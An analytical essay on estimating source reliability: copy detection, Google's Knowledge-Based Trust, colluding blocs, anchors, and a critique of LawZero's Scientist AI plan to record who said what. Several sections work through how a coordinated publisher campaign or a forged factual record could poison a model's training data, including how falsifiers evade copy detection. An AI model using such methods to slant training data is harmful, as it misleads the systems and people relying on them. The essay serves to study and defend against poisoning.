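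Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate of independent sources, $n$ the number of possible wrong answers and $c$ the share of a copier's answers that it copies. Each fact on which two sources overlap multiplies the odds of copying by one of three factors:

| Comparison | Factor | With ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | $1-c+c/(1-\varepsilon)$ | 1.2 |
| Same false answer | $1-c+cn/\varepsilon$ | 400 |
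| Different answers | $1-c$ | 0.2 |

If copying has a prior probability of 20%, ten shared true answers raise it to 61%, while one shared false answer raises it to 99%.

Finding copiers and deciding which answers are false each depend on the other, so the algorithm alternates, as Dawid and Skene's does. It starts by assuming the same error rate for every source, estimates the probability of copying for each pair of sources, and gives probable copies less weight. Then it recalculates the answers and each source's accuracy. Checking for copying in the first round is important because otherwise a much-copied source can win the vote immediately, and the mistakes it shares with its copiers then look like correct answers.

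Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about all five, but two others have copied a third source's errors. A simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong, and TruthFinder accepts every answer from the copied source. Dong and colleagues' algorithm gets all five employers right. After 11 rounds, it estimates the sources' accuracies at 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%, compared with true figures of 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

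They also tested it on 24,364 listings of book authors from 877 online bookshops, checking the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Books with the correct author list |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy only | 79% |
| Discounting copies only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with credit for similar answers | 89% |

Being copied often was not a sign of quality. A simple vote among only the ten bookshops that others had apparently copied most was right 58% of the time. In a simulation where four-fifths of the sources were copiers, weighting votes by accuracy without checking for copying did worse than a simple vote.

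Another simulation tested deliberate falsification. A group of sources agreed on one false answer and tried to outvote 25 others. The group's leader answered other questions independently, and the rest of the group copied some or all of the leader's answers.

| Leader's accuracy on other questions | Share of answers copied | Falsifiers needed to change one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | More than 1,000 |
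| 50% | 80% | About 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 6 |
| 100% | 80% | 4 |

Crude copying fails almost completely, but a few sources can succeed by answering enough questions separately or by being accurate elsewhere.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

In the largest experiment of this kind, *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) scored 119 million web pages for trustworthiness, which they defined as the probability that a fact stated by a page is correct. They used 16 programs at Google to extract 2.8 billion statements in a simple form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

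Extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages contained, so the method estimates both kinds of error. It first calculates how likely each page is to contain a given statement, based on which programs found it there and which did not. Next it calculates the probability of each possible fact from the pages that state it. It then scores each page by the average probability of its facts, re-estimates the quality of the extraction programs, and repeats the process.

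In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two do not mention it. Because the programs that extract this information make errors, they produce 12 reports of each nationality. After accounting for the quality of the programs, and assuming each page is right 60% of the time, the method gives "USA" a probability of 99.5% and "Kenya" 0.4%.

The researchers checked a random sample of 100 websites with Knowledge-Based Trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a high PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's standing. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for Knowledge-Based Trust. This is good evidence that checking facts measures something that link-based measures don't.

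By default, the method assumed that every page was right 80% of the time. When it instead took starting scores from Freebase, a database of established facts, its average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied more than half the labels used to measure that error, so the improvement may be partly circular.

Many pages had too little data to score. More than a billion yielded only one extracted statement each, so the researchers tried pooling small pages from the same website. They left out copy detection, which they could not yet run on billions of sources.

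### Why a colluding bloc can win

An algorithm that doesn't account for collusion can score less accurate sources as more reliable. Suppose five sources answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Three collude and always give the same answers, which are right 60% of the time. The other two are honest, answer independently, and are each right 90% of the time. The algorithm starts by assuming that all five are independent and right 80% of the time, then alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each source's accuracy.

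| | Each bloc member | Each honest source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 80% | 80% |
| After one round | 93% | 65% |
| After two rounds | 99.9% | 58% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |

The 58% is how often an honest source agrees with the bloc. A better starting point would not solve the problem, because the algorithm fits a hidden set of answers to explain the agreement between sources, and the bloc's shared script explains that agreement better than the truth does. Under the algorithm's assumption that the sources are independent, typical answers from these five would be about 10<sup>48</sup> times as probable given the wrong scores as given the true ones.

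Copy detection would catch this bloc because its members never disagree. At the earlier 80% copying rate, their three votes would count as about 1.24, less than the honest pair's two. But a bloc whose members answered half the questions separately would be much harder to identify.

Even without collusion, two explanations fit yes-or-no answers equally well. If we switch the presumed correct answer to each question and replace each source's accuracy $A$ with $1-A$, the probability of every source's statements stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the answers alone whether most sources are right or most are wrong. Starting every source at 80% accuracy assumes that most are right, which is usually sensible but gives the wrong result on a topic where most sources are mistaken.

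Questions with many possible answers make reliability easier to estimate if errors are scattered, because independent sources will then seldom agree on a false answer. Google's method relies on this redundancy across sources, but coordinated sources can defeat it by giving the same false answer. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the witness models they study solves the basic problem of building up knowledge from testimony alone.

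An anchor is a question whose answer the learner knows independently of the sources it is testing. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are anchors, and they show that each bloc member is right 60% of the time and each honest source 90%. For a yes-or-no question, the weight of a source is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

$$\text{weight} = \ln\frac{A}{1-A}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41, \qquad \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20$$

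The bloc's three votes have a total weight of 1.2, and the two honest sources' votes have a total weight of 4.4. If the honest sources both disagree with the bloc, the odds are 24 to 1 in their favour, or 54 to 1 if the learner also counts the bloc as a single source. If the honest sources disagree with each other, their votes cancel and the bloc decides the answer.

Anchors reveal how often sources are wrong, but weights based on accuracy cannot remove errors that the best sources share.

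### Too few anchors

A source's accuracy remains very uncertain when there are few anchors. If a source gets 9 out of 10 right and every accuracy was equally likely beforehand, its true accuracy has a 95% chance of being between 59% and 98%. The corresponding weights run from 0.35 to 3.8, so the appropriate influence for the source could vary more than tenfold.

When a learner tests many sources, some are likely to score well by luck. Out of 1,000 sources that answer ten yes-or-no anchor questions at random, about 11 will get at least nine right. Instead of simply trusting the top scorers, the learner should start its estimate for each source at the typical accuracy of such sources and move it away from that value only as the source's results accumulate.

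Having few known answers also makes it hard to choose an algorithm. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares twelve truth-discovery methods and uses synthetic data to show that such comparisons are biased when few answers are known.

### Sources that are honest almost everywhere

A source can be right on every anchor and still contain lies about the one subject its owner cares about. In the simulation by Dong and colleagues, four otherwise accurate falsifiers were enough to change one answer. Their true statements gave them a high weight and were only weak evidence of copying. Changing five answers took more than 700 falsifiers, because each additional shared falsehood made the copying easier to detect.

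A publisher can build a good record with little effort by stating trivial facts. Of the 15 high-scoring websites that Google's researchers did not judge trustworthy, 12 had too many trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site's statement that its films are in Hindi. A propaganda site could likewise improve its record by publishing thousands of correct birth dates.

Suppose a source is right 99% of the time on yes-or-no anchors. Taken at face value, its assertion of a new claim multiplies the odds by 99. Now allow a probability $s$ that the source has an agenda on this subject and would assert the claim whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio becomes

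$$\frac{(1-s)\times 0.99+s}{(1-s)\times 0.01+s}$$

With $s = 0.05$, the ratio is about 17. Even perfect accuracy on the anchors could raise it only to 20, because it cannot exceed $1/s$. More anchors on unrelated subjects would not change that limit. The learner would need anchors on the subject itself, or sources with different interests, and a disputed subject often has few of either.

Scoring a source separately on each subject helps if there is enough data. For example, Google's method could treat a website's birth dates and nationalities as separate sources, but finer divisions leave fewer facts for judging each one.

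### Explaining away unwelcome evidence

A learner that allows for dishonest sources can end up treating accurate ones as liars. Suppose it holds ten unrelated beliefs, each with 95% confidence, and all ten are false. It then meets a source that contradicts all ten. The learner starts out treating the source as equally likely to be right 90% of the time or to be a liar that is right only 10% of the time.

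The learner expects an honest source to contradict each belief with a probability of 14%, and a liar to do so with a probability of 86%. After ten contradictions, it puts the odds that the source is lying at about 76 million to 1. It then reverses the source's statements, and its confidence in each false belief rises from 95% to 99.4%. If it had considered that the source might be guessing at random instead of lying, it would have ignored the source and stayed at about 95%. Allowing for liars is therefore risky when a learner can check sources only against its own beliefs.

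Explaining evidence away can also be reasonable, as when inspectors who find radioactive residue everywhere in a country suspect their instruments. But the same reasoning can leave two learners in permanent disagreement. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, both learners are almost certain that sources are informative, but they expect slightly different accuracies. Suppose one expects between 79.5% and 80.5% of statements to assert a claim if it is true, and the other expects between 81.5% and 82.5%. If the claim is false, each expects the same share to deny it. Each also allows a one-in-a-million chance that the statements carry no information. The first learner initially gives the claim a probability of one-third, and the second gives it two-thirds.

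If 80% of statements assert the claim, both learners are nearly certain that it is true after 1,000 statements, because a sample of that size cannot clearly distinguish 80% from 82%. A sample of 100,000 can. The first learner remains certain, but the second now considers the statements uninformative and returns to a probability of two-thirds. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that when uncertainty about the sources is small, learners can agree closely for a long time and still diverge as the evidence becomes more precise.

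With these priors, the learners' final beliefs differ by at least a third, whatever share of statements assert the claim. Anchors could prevent this. A few thousand statements about claims already known to be true would show both learners that about 80% of statements about such claims assert them, and the second learner would then have no reason to dismiss the evidence.

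## Training on records of who said what

A learner can estimate a source's reliability only if it knows which statements came from that source. Ordinary training text often omits the source or buries it in the prose. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to record the source explicitly. Before training its Scientist AI, LawZero would replace a sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1932" with a record that a particular guidebook said so in a particular year. That record is true even if the guidebook is wrong. LawZero calls this step contextualization.

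Contextualizing claims by recording who made them separates what people say from what is true, and it provides evidence about sources. But a learner that reads only accurate records of false claims can still conclude that the claims are true.

### Communication acts and factual observations

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and colleagues, June 2026, revised July 2026) describes the design. The core of the system, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code is true.

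The training data contain two kinds of record. A communication act records that a named agent said or wrote something, along with the source, the venue and the time. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. The two kinds have different syntax, so a neural network can easily tell them apart. Most ordinary text, including greetings and expressions of taste, which are neither true nor false, becomes communication acts. For example, "Hello!" becomes a record that someone said "Hello!".

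The syntax also determines what users can ask. In the corpus where 70% of the sentences about the bridge's opening date say 1932, the best next-token predictor gives 1932 a probability of 0.7, whether or not that date is correct. The Predictor could learn the same 70% as a fact about what guidebooks say, and still give a different answer when asked in factual syntax whether the bridge opened in 1932.

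Putting "someone wrote that" in front of every sentence would not be enough, because true and false claims would get the same prefix and the likelihood ratios between theories would stay the same. Any new information has to come from the details of each record, such as its source and date, and from the factual observations. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

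### The truth of a claim as a latent variable

A latent variable is something a learner cannot observe and has to infer. Under Requirement 4.6 of the paper, the system must treat the truth of a claim as a latent variable whenever it explains a communication act that asserts that claim. The Explainer component proposes other latent variables, such as the writer's motives, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. If a guidebook gives 1932 as the year the bridge opened, the system has to estimate the probability that this is true, and it can also consider whether the guidebook copied an encyclopedia.

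The requirement is meant for subjects such as history and psychology, where nearly all the data are communication acts. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained that the verified facts are included mainly to teach the network factual syntax. Training on a theorem helps the network learn the form in which users will later ask about psychology, even though the theorem contains no information about psychology.

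Requirement 4.6 forces the system to make an estimate, but it does not make the estimate correct. For a source $S$ and a claim $X$, the probability of the record is

$$P(S \text{ asserts } X) = P(X)\,P(S \text{ asserts } X \mid X) + P(\neg X)\,P(S \text{ asserts } X \mid \neg X)$$

Suppose a learner assigns probability 0.2 to 1932 being the right year, and expects a guidebook to assert 1932 with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.1 if it is not. The learner then assigns the record of that assertion a probability of 0.26. A second learner that assigns 0.8 to 1932, and expects the guidebook to assert it with probability 0.2 if it is right and 0.5 if it is not, also gets 0.26. This record alone therefore cannot show which learner is right. Records of what the guidebook asserts on questions with known answers can help, which is the role of anchors.

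Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, illustrate the benefit of contextualization by imagining an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on it would repeat the claim, and every extra copy would make the problem harder to fix. With contextualization, each copy would instead teach the model about the people who make the claim, without necessarily leading it to treat the claim as true. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the best explanation for these claims would be a group of people who share a false belief, because that fits everything else known about the planet.

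This works for the shape of the Earth because the declarations are almost equally likely whether the Earth is flat or round. A statement leaves the probability of its claim unchanged only when the statement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If every statement were like this, the system could learn no history from books. It has to let a guidebook that gives the date 1932 raise the probability of that date, so enough mistaken guidebooks can mislead it.

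The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that current language models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said that the models pick up biases that most people share. Those biases are a better test of contextualization than belief in a flat Earth, because fewer people in the corpus contradict them.

### What the accuracy argument assumes about the data

Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computation the Predictor will approach the Bayesian posterior for its data, and that with enough data this posterior will settle questions whose answers can be deduced from observations. The second claim depends on several assumptions about the data and the theories.

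Requirement 3.11 is that the set of causal models considered includes at least one correct model. A causal model is a theory of how each variable depends on others. The models can use language, mathematics and code of any length, so the set would include one in which a tourist board arranged for websites to misdate the bridge. As with the guardrail's theories, a long model may start with a very low probability.

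Requirement 3.16 is that the data are informative:

$$I_{P_0}(D_n; W) \;\longrightarrow\; I_{P_0}(\mathcal{O}; W) \qquad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

Here $D_n$ is the first $n$ records, $W$ is the causal model, and $\mathcal{O}$ is everything someone could observe directly or deduce from those observations. The mutual information $I_{P_0}$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another under the prior $P_0$. The data must therefore eventually reveal as much about the causal model as all possible observations would. If no possible observation settles when the bridge opened, a corpus can meet this requirement and still leave the year undetermined.

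Assumption 4.10 is that, with enough data, the most probable causal models will typically give a central role to factual latent variables, meaning properties of the world rather than things people said. Bengio and colleagues argue that people's beliefs usually have causes in the world, and that one fact can explain many statements in different contexts. A compound's toxicity, for example, can explain warnings in journals, on labels and in safety manuals.

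Assumption 4.10 concerns the type of variable a learner uses to explain its data, not whether the learner has the variable's value right. "The bridge opened in 1932" is false but still describes a property of the world, so a learner that explains forty websites by that date satisfies the assumption just as well as one that explains them by a publisher's plan to mislead visitors.

The framework could help with missing records because its theories can model which records enter the dataset. A theory can include journals that publish only positive drug trials, as in the earlier example of 200 laboratories.

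Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody has selected the data to bring about a particular effect when the system is deployed. They think such an attack would be difficult, especially with contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident, but their paper doesn't cover how to prevent it. A corpus can be slanted without violating this condition, since a tourist board that wants to fool visitors may never have thought about AI.

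They claim only partial protection against poisoning. A planted record is evidence that some source made a statement, and the statement being true is only one possible explanation for that. They add that attacks that systematically affect the training data or the contextualization step remain possible.

The paper's separate safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but it measures danger using the posterior rather than the truth. Like the 2024 bound on harm, it would not protect a town whose biased inspection records made a corroded pipe look sound.

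### A campaign looks like a shared fact

Suppose one publisher secretly wrote pages on forty websites, all saying that a bridge opened in 1932, when it actually opened in 1931. The learner compares theories by counting the bits needed to describe each theory and then, using that theory, the forty statements. Each bit saved doubles a theory's posterior probability relative to its rivals.

As in the original bridge example, the learner starts with odds of 4 to 1 for 1931, so any theory with 1932 needs 2 extra bits. It assumes that independent sites are right 90% of the time, so a correct statement from one takes 0.15 bits and a wrong one takes 3.3. Suppose also that describing the secret publisher takes 30 bits, after which the publisher's statements take none.

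| Theory | Bits for the theory | Bits for the statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1932, independent sites | 2 | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Opened in 1931, independent sites all wrong | 0 | 132.9 | 132.9 |
| Opened in 1931, one publisher | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Opened in 1932, one publisher | 32 | 0 | 32 |

The false date explains the agreement in about 125 fewer bits than forty separate mistakes would. Assumption 4.10 relies on this kind of saving, but here the campaign produced it with a falsehood.

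A broad Bayesian learner would still end with odds of about 4 million to 1 for the false date, 1932, even though its hypotheses include a campaign in which one publisher wrote everything. The earlier learners excluded that theory by assuming independent sources. Defenders of the design can reply that the publisher theory takes 103 fewer bits than forty separate mistakes, but it is still 22 bits longer than the theory with the false date.

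If every page gave 1932, the agreement could eventually expose the campaign, because the publisher theory would become the shortest once there were 185 sites. The publisher can prevent this by giving 1931 on a tenth of the pages. Both theories then need the same number of bits to encode the statements, so the theory with the false date stays 28 bits shorter however many pages there are, which favors it by about 268 million to 1.

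### When metadata and measurements expose a campaign

Suppose the metadata show that all forty sites were registered in the same month, and that an independent site would have had a 1% chance of being registered then. The theories with independent sites now need another 6.6 bits for each site, or 266 in total. The publisher theories need 6.6 bits only once, to specify the month. They become far more probable, so the learner is nearly certain that one publisher wrote all the pages.

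The date could still be true, because a publisher could promote a true date as well as a false one. The two publisher theories still differ by the 2 bits they started with, so the learner returns to odds of 4 to 1 for 1931. The metadata have removed the campaign's influence on those odds without adding any evidence about the bridge.

If the learner went further and assumed that secret publishers usually promote falsehoods, someone could discredit a true claim by running an easily detected secret campaign in its favour.

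Direct measurements can settle when the bridge opened. Suppose the log of an automatic toll counter is 99 times as probable if the bridge opened in 1931 as if it did not. How much the log changes the learner's belief depends on what the learner has already concluded from the websites.

| Evidence | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| Forty statements | 4 million to 1 for 1932 |
| Statements and toll log | 40,000 to 1 for 1932 |
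| Statements and shared registration month | 4 to 1 for 1931 |
| Statements, shared month and toll log | 396 to 1 for 1931 |

Without the metadata, the learner would need four independent records as strong as the toll log before it favoured 1931.

A publisher's history can also make a campaign easier to detect. If the learner has already linked the forty sites through other false claims, it does not need to spend the 30 bits again. If attributing one more claim to the same publisher takes only 3 bits, the probability of 1931 is about 78%, even without the registration dates or the toll log. When a publisher lies about many things the learner can check, the learner therefore gives less weight to its other claims too.

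A campaign wins when it concerns something that few instruments have measured and its metadata look ordinary. The tourist board could meet both conditions by persuading forty established websites to change the date. The sites' registration dates, authors and addresses would all be genuine, so they would not expose the campaign. A flat-Earth campaign is much harder to win, because independent measurements of the planet are plentiful and the people who deny them are easy to identify.

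These results depend on a secret publisher taking 30 bits to describe. If it took only 5, the forty false pages would lower the probability of 1931 only from the original 80% to 73%. But a learner that suspects campaigns so easily also learns little from honest agreement, and forty honest sites that agreed on 1931 would raise the probability only from 80% to 85%.

### Forged sources and false facts

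At a talk in November 2025, an audience member asked what would happen if someone who knew about the design poisoned the data. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) replied that developers would have to secure the pipeline and check that each page came from the site named in its record. Bengio also said that using different syntax for instructions and data would prevent planted text from acting as a command.

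Checking a page's address does not establish who wrote the page or whether its attributions are correct. For example, a planted page might falsely attribute a date of 1932 for the bridge to the city archive. The contextualization program should record that the website attributed the date to the archive. If it instead recorded that the archive gave the date, it would make the planted claim appear as reliable as the archive.

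The learner treats every record as true. This is harmless for a record that somebody said something, because the learner can still assign a low probability to what they said. But if a factual observation wrongly gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 instead of 1931, the probability of 1931 becomes zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualization may introduce rare errors, and they recommend data-quality checks and more abstention where safety matters. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio expected a small percentage of errors among the verified facts to make little difference. This is reasonable for most subjects, but when the answer to a question depends on one record, an error in that record can make the answer wrong even if the overall error rate is low.

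A more cautious record of a measurement would state what the instrument displayed and treat the true value as a latent variable. If a gauge displays 9 millimetres for the thickness of a pipe wall, the record of that reading is true even if the gauge is broken. Bengio similarly suggested in the interview that scientific observations might need their own syntax because they can be noisy or even fraudulent.

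LawZero's examples do not consistently separate factual statements from communication acts. *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but later reserves factual syntax for direct measurements, program outputs and proven mathematical results. Bengio and colleagues say that scientific theories found in text should count as communication acts, yet they give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of factual syntax.

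The inconsistency matters even though both examples are well established. A rule that admitted well-established conclusions in 1950 would probably have admitted the claim that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Once that claim was in factual syntax, the better counts of 1956 could not have corrected it.

### Can language models learn which sources to trust?

Recording sources helps only if the model learns to use that information. Naming credible sources made little difference when Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models, but models can learn which sources to trust when the training data contain examples of how reliable those sources are.

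In 2023, Krasheninnikov, Krueger and colleagues invented aliases for famous people and fine-tuned language models on definitions linking the aliases to the people, together with questions and answers about those people. One random string marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and another marked definitions that did not. They then trained the models on new definitions without any answers. The models made more use of the definitions carrying the string that had marked correct ones.

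The researchers called this implicit meta-learning, because the models had learned how much to learn from different texts without being directly trained to. It occurred in both pretrained models and models trained from scratch, and it tended to be stronger in larger models. The questions and answers provided the evidence of which texts were reliable. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn to trust a label.

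*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows why next-token training can reward a model for tracking truthfulness. In its artificial corpus, each text makes two statements about different subjects. Usually both are correct, but in a small fraction of texts random errors replace the correct answers. A model can therefore predict the second statement better if it tracks whether the first was correct. In this simple setting, training made true and false statements separable by a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, as they are in large language models.

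Using a text's first statement to predict its second can improve the prediction substantially. Suppose 80% of texts are truthful and each answer in the rest is drawn at random from 100 possibilities. A model that has already learned the correct answers but ignores the first statement has an average log loss of 2.03 bits on the second. Using the first statement reduces this to 1.35 bits.

This result depends on the errors being random. If all the untruthful texts followed one false rule, the model would still benefit from inferring which group a text belonged to, but it would need anchors to determine which group was right.

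Larger experiments with source metadata have mostly measured general performance. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address before its text and removes the addresses near the end of training, so that the finished model also works without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way used 33% less data to match the performance of ordinary training. Adding a suitable address to the prompt improved performance further. Wikipedia's address reduced harmful output, and an invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved answers to common-knowledge questions.

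No site existed at the invented address, so the model could not have learned how reliable it was. The address probably worked by suggesting a type of text. Metadata can therefore steer a model towards the style of a good source, but this does not show that the model has checked the source's accuracy. The researchers did not study how this training interacts with the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

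Training with metadata can also make a model worse at handling text without it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used texts generated from artificial grammars, so the researchers knew the hidden features that shaped each text. With short prompts, models trained with metadata inferred those features less accurately than models trained without metadata. With longer prompts, both inferred the features about equally well, and the models trained with metadata did better on tasks that depended on those features. A model trained on text with named sources may therefore struggle with a short, anonymous claim.

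Models also have difficulty using source cues in their prompts. The SMeL Test, a benchmark published in August 2025, examines whether language models filter out untrustworthy information in the text they are given. No model succeeded consistently, and even the best commercial model failed up to 70% of the time. Reasoning models tended to score higher, but larger models did not always do better than smaller ones. Newer models may have improved, but the test shows that a model can be given a source's name and still use the source badly.

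### LawZero's plans and outside criticism

None of these experiments trained a model on a fully contextualized corpus and asked it, in factual syntax, about claims known only from testimony. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described two planned approaches. One is to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other is to fine-tune an existing model with LawZero's objective and data format, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. Both would measure honesty and general ability.

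Bengio reported that most of the open models LawZero tried lost performance on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new training method reduces ability. Bengio gave no results on honesty. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no experiment on contextualization, but the list was incomplete, since it also omitted the June paper.

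Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether a trained Predictor distinguishes "X" from "someone said X" and whether its answers stay the same across paraphrases and translations. These tests are useful, but a model that had accepted a campaign's claim could pass them all. A more direct test would add sources to a corpus of coherent errors, such as Krestnikov's mathematics problems. Some sources would follow a false rule, and only some of the problems would have verified answers. Researchers could ask the model about the rest in factual syntax and compare its answers with those of a model trained without source records.

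Such a test might also detect a problem Bengio raised in the November 2025 talk. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said the meanings of the latent variables might drift, although there were arguments that they should not. For example, "X is true" might come to mean "most reputable sources say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that a mistaken meaning would need a longer description to fit measurements, contradictions, translations and claims from many contexts. This is persuasive where measurements sometimes disagree with reputable opinion, but if the only evidence is what reputable sources say, the data could not distinguish the two meanings.

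The online critique *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects more broadly that without causal assumptions or the ability to act, a system cannot identify the correct causal model, however much data it has. One reader replied that it is useful to assume people are usually right when they describe causes. That assumption is a weak defence for a corpus in which people have systematically misdescribed causes.

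A better reply is that a corpus can contain the results of experiments that other people ran. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could learn from the recorded actions of any agent. Someone can learn what a drug causes just by reading about a randomised trial of it. But the reader then depends on an honest report of the trial, so the objection becomes another question about whether sources are reliable.

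Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI would average their predictions. It would not seek an experiment to choose between them. Bengio expects the system to fail by being uncertain on subjects with too little evidence. Averaging produces that uncertainty only when the prior gives both theories substantial weight. If the publisher of the bridge pages matches the pattern of honest mistakes and leaves no trace in the metadata, the average will favor the wrong year by about 268 million to 1.
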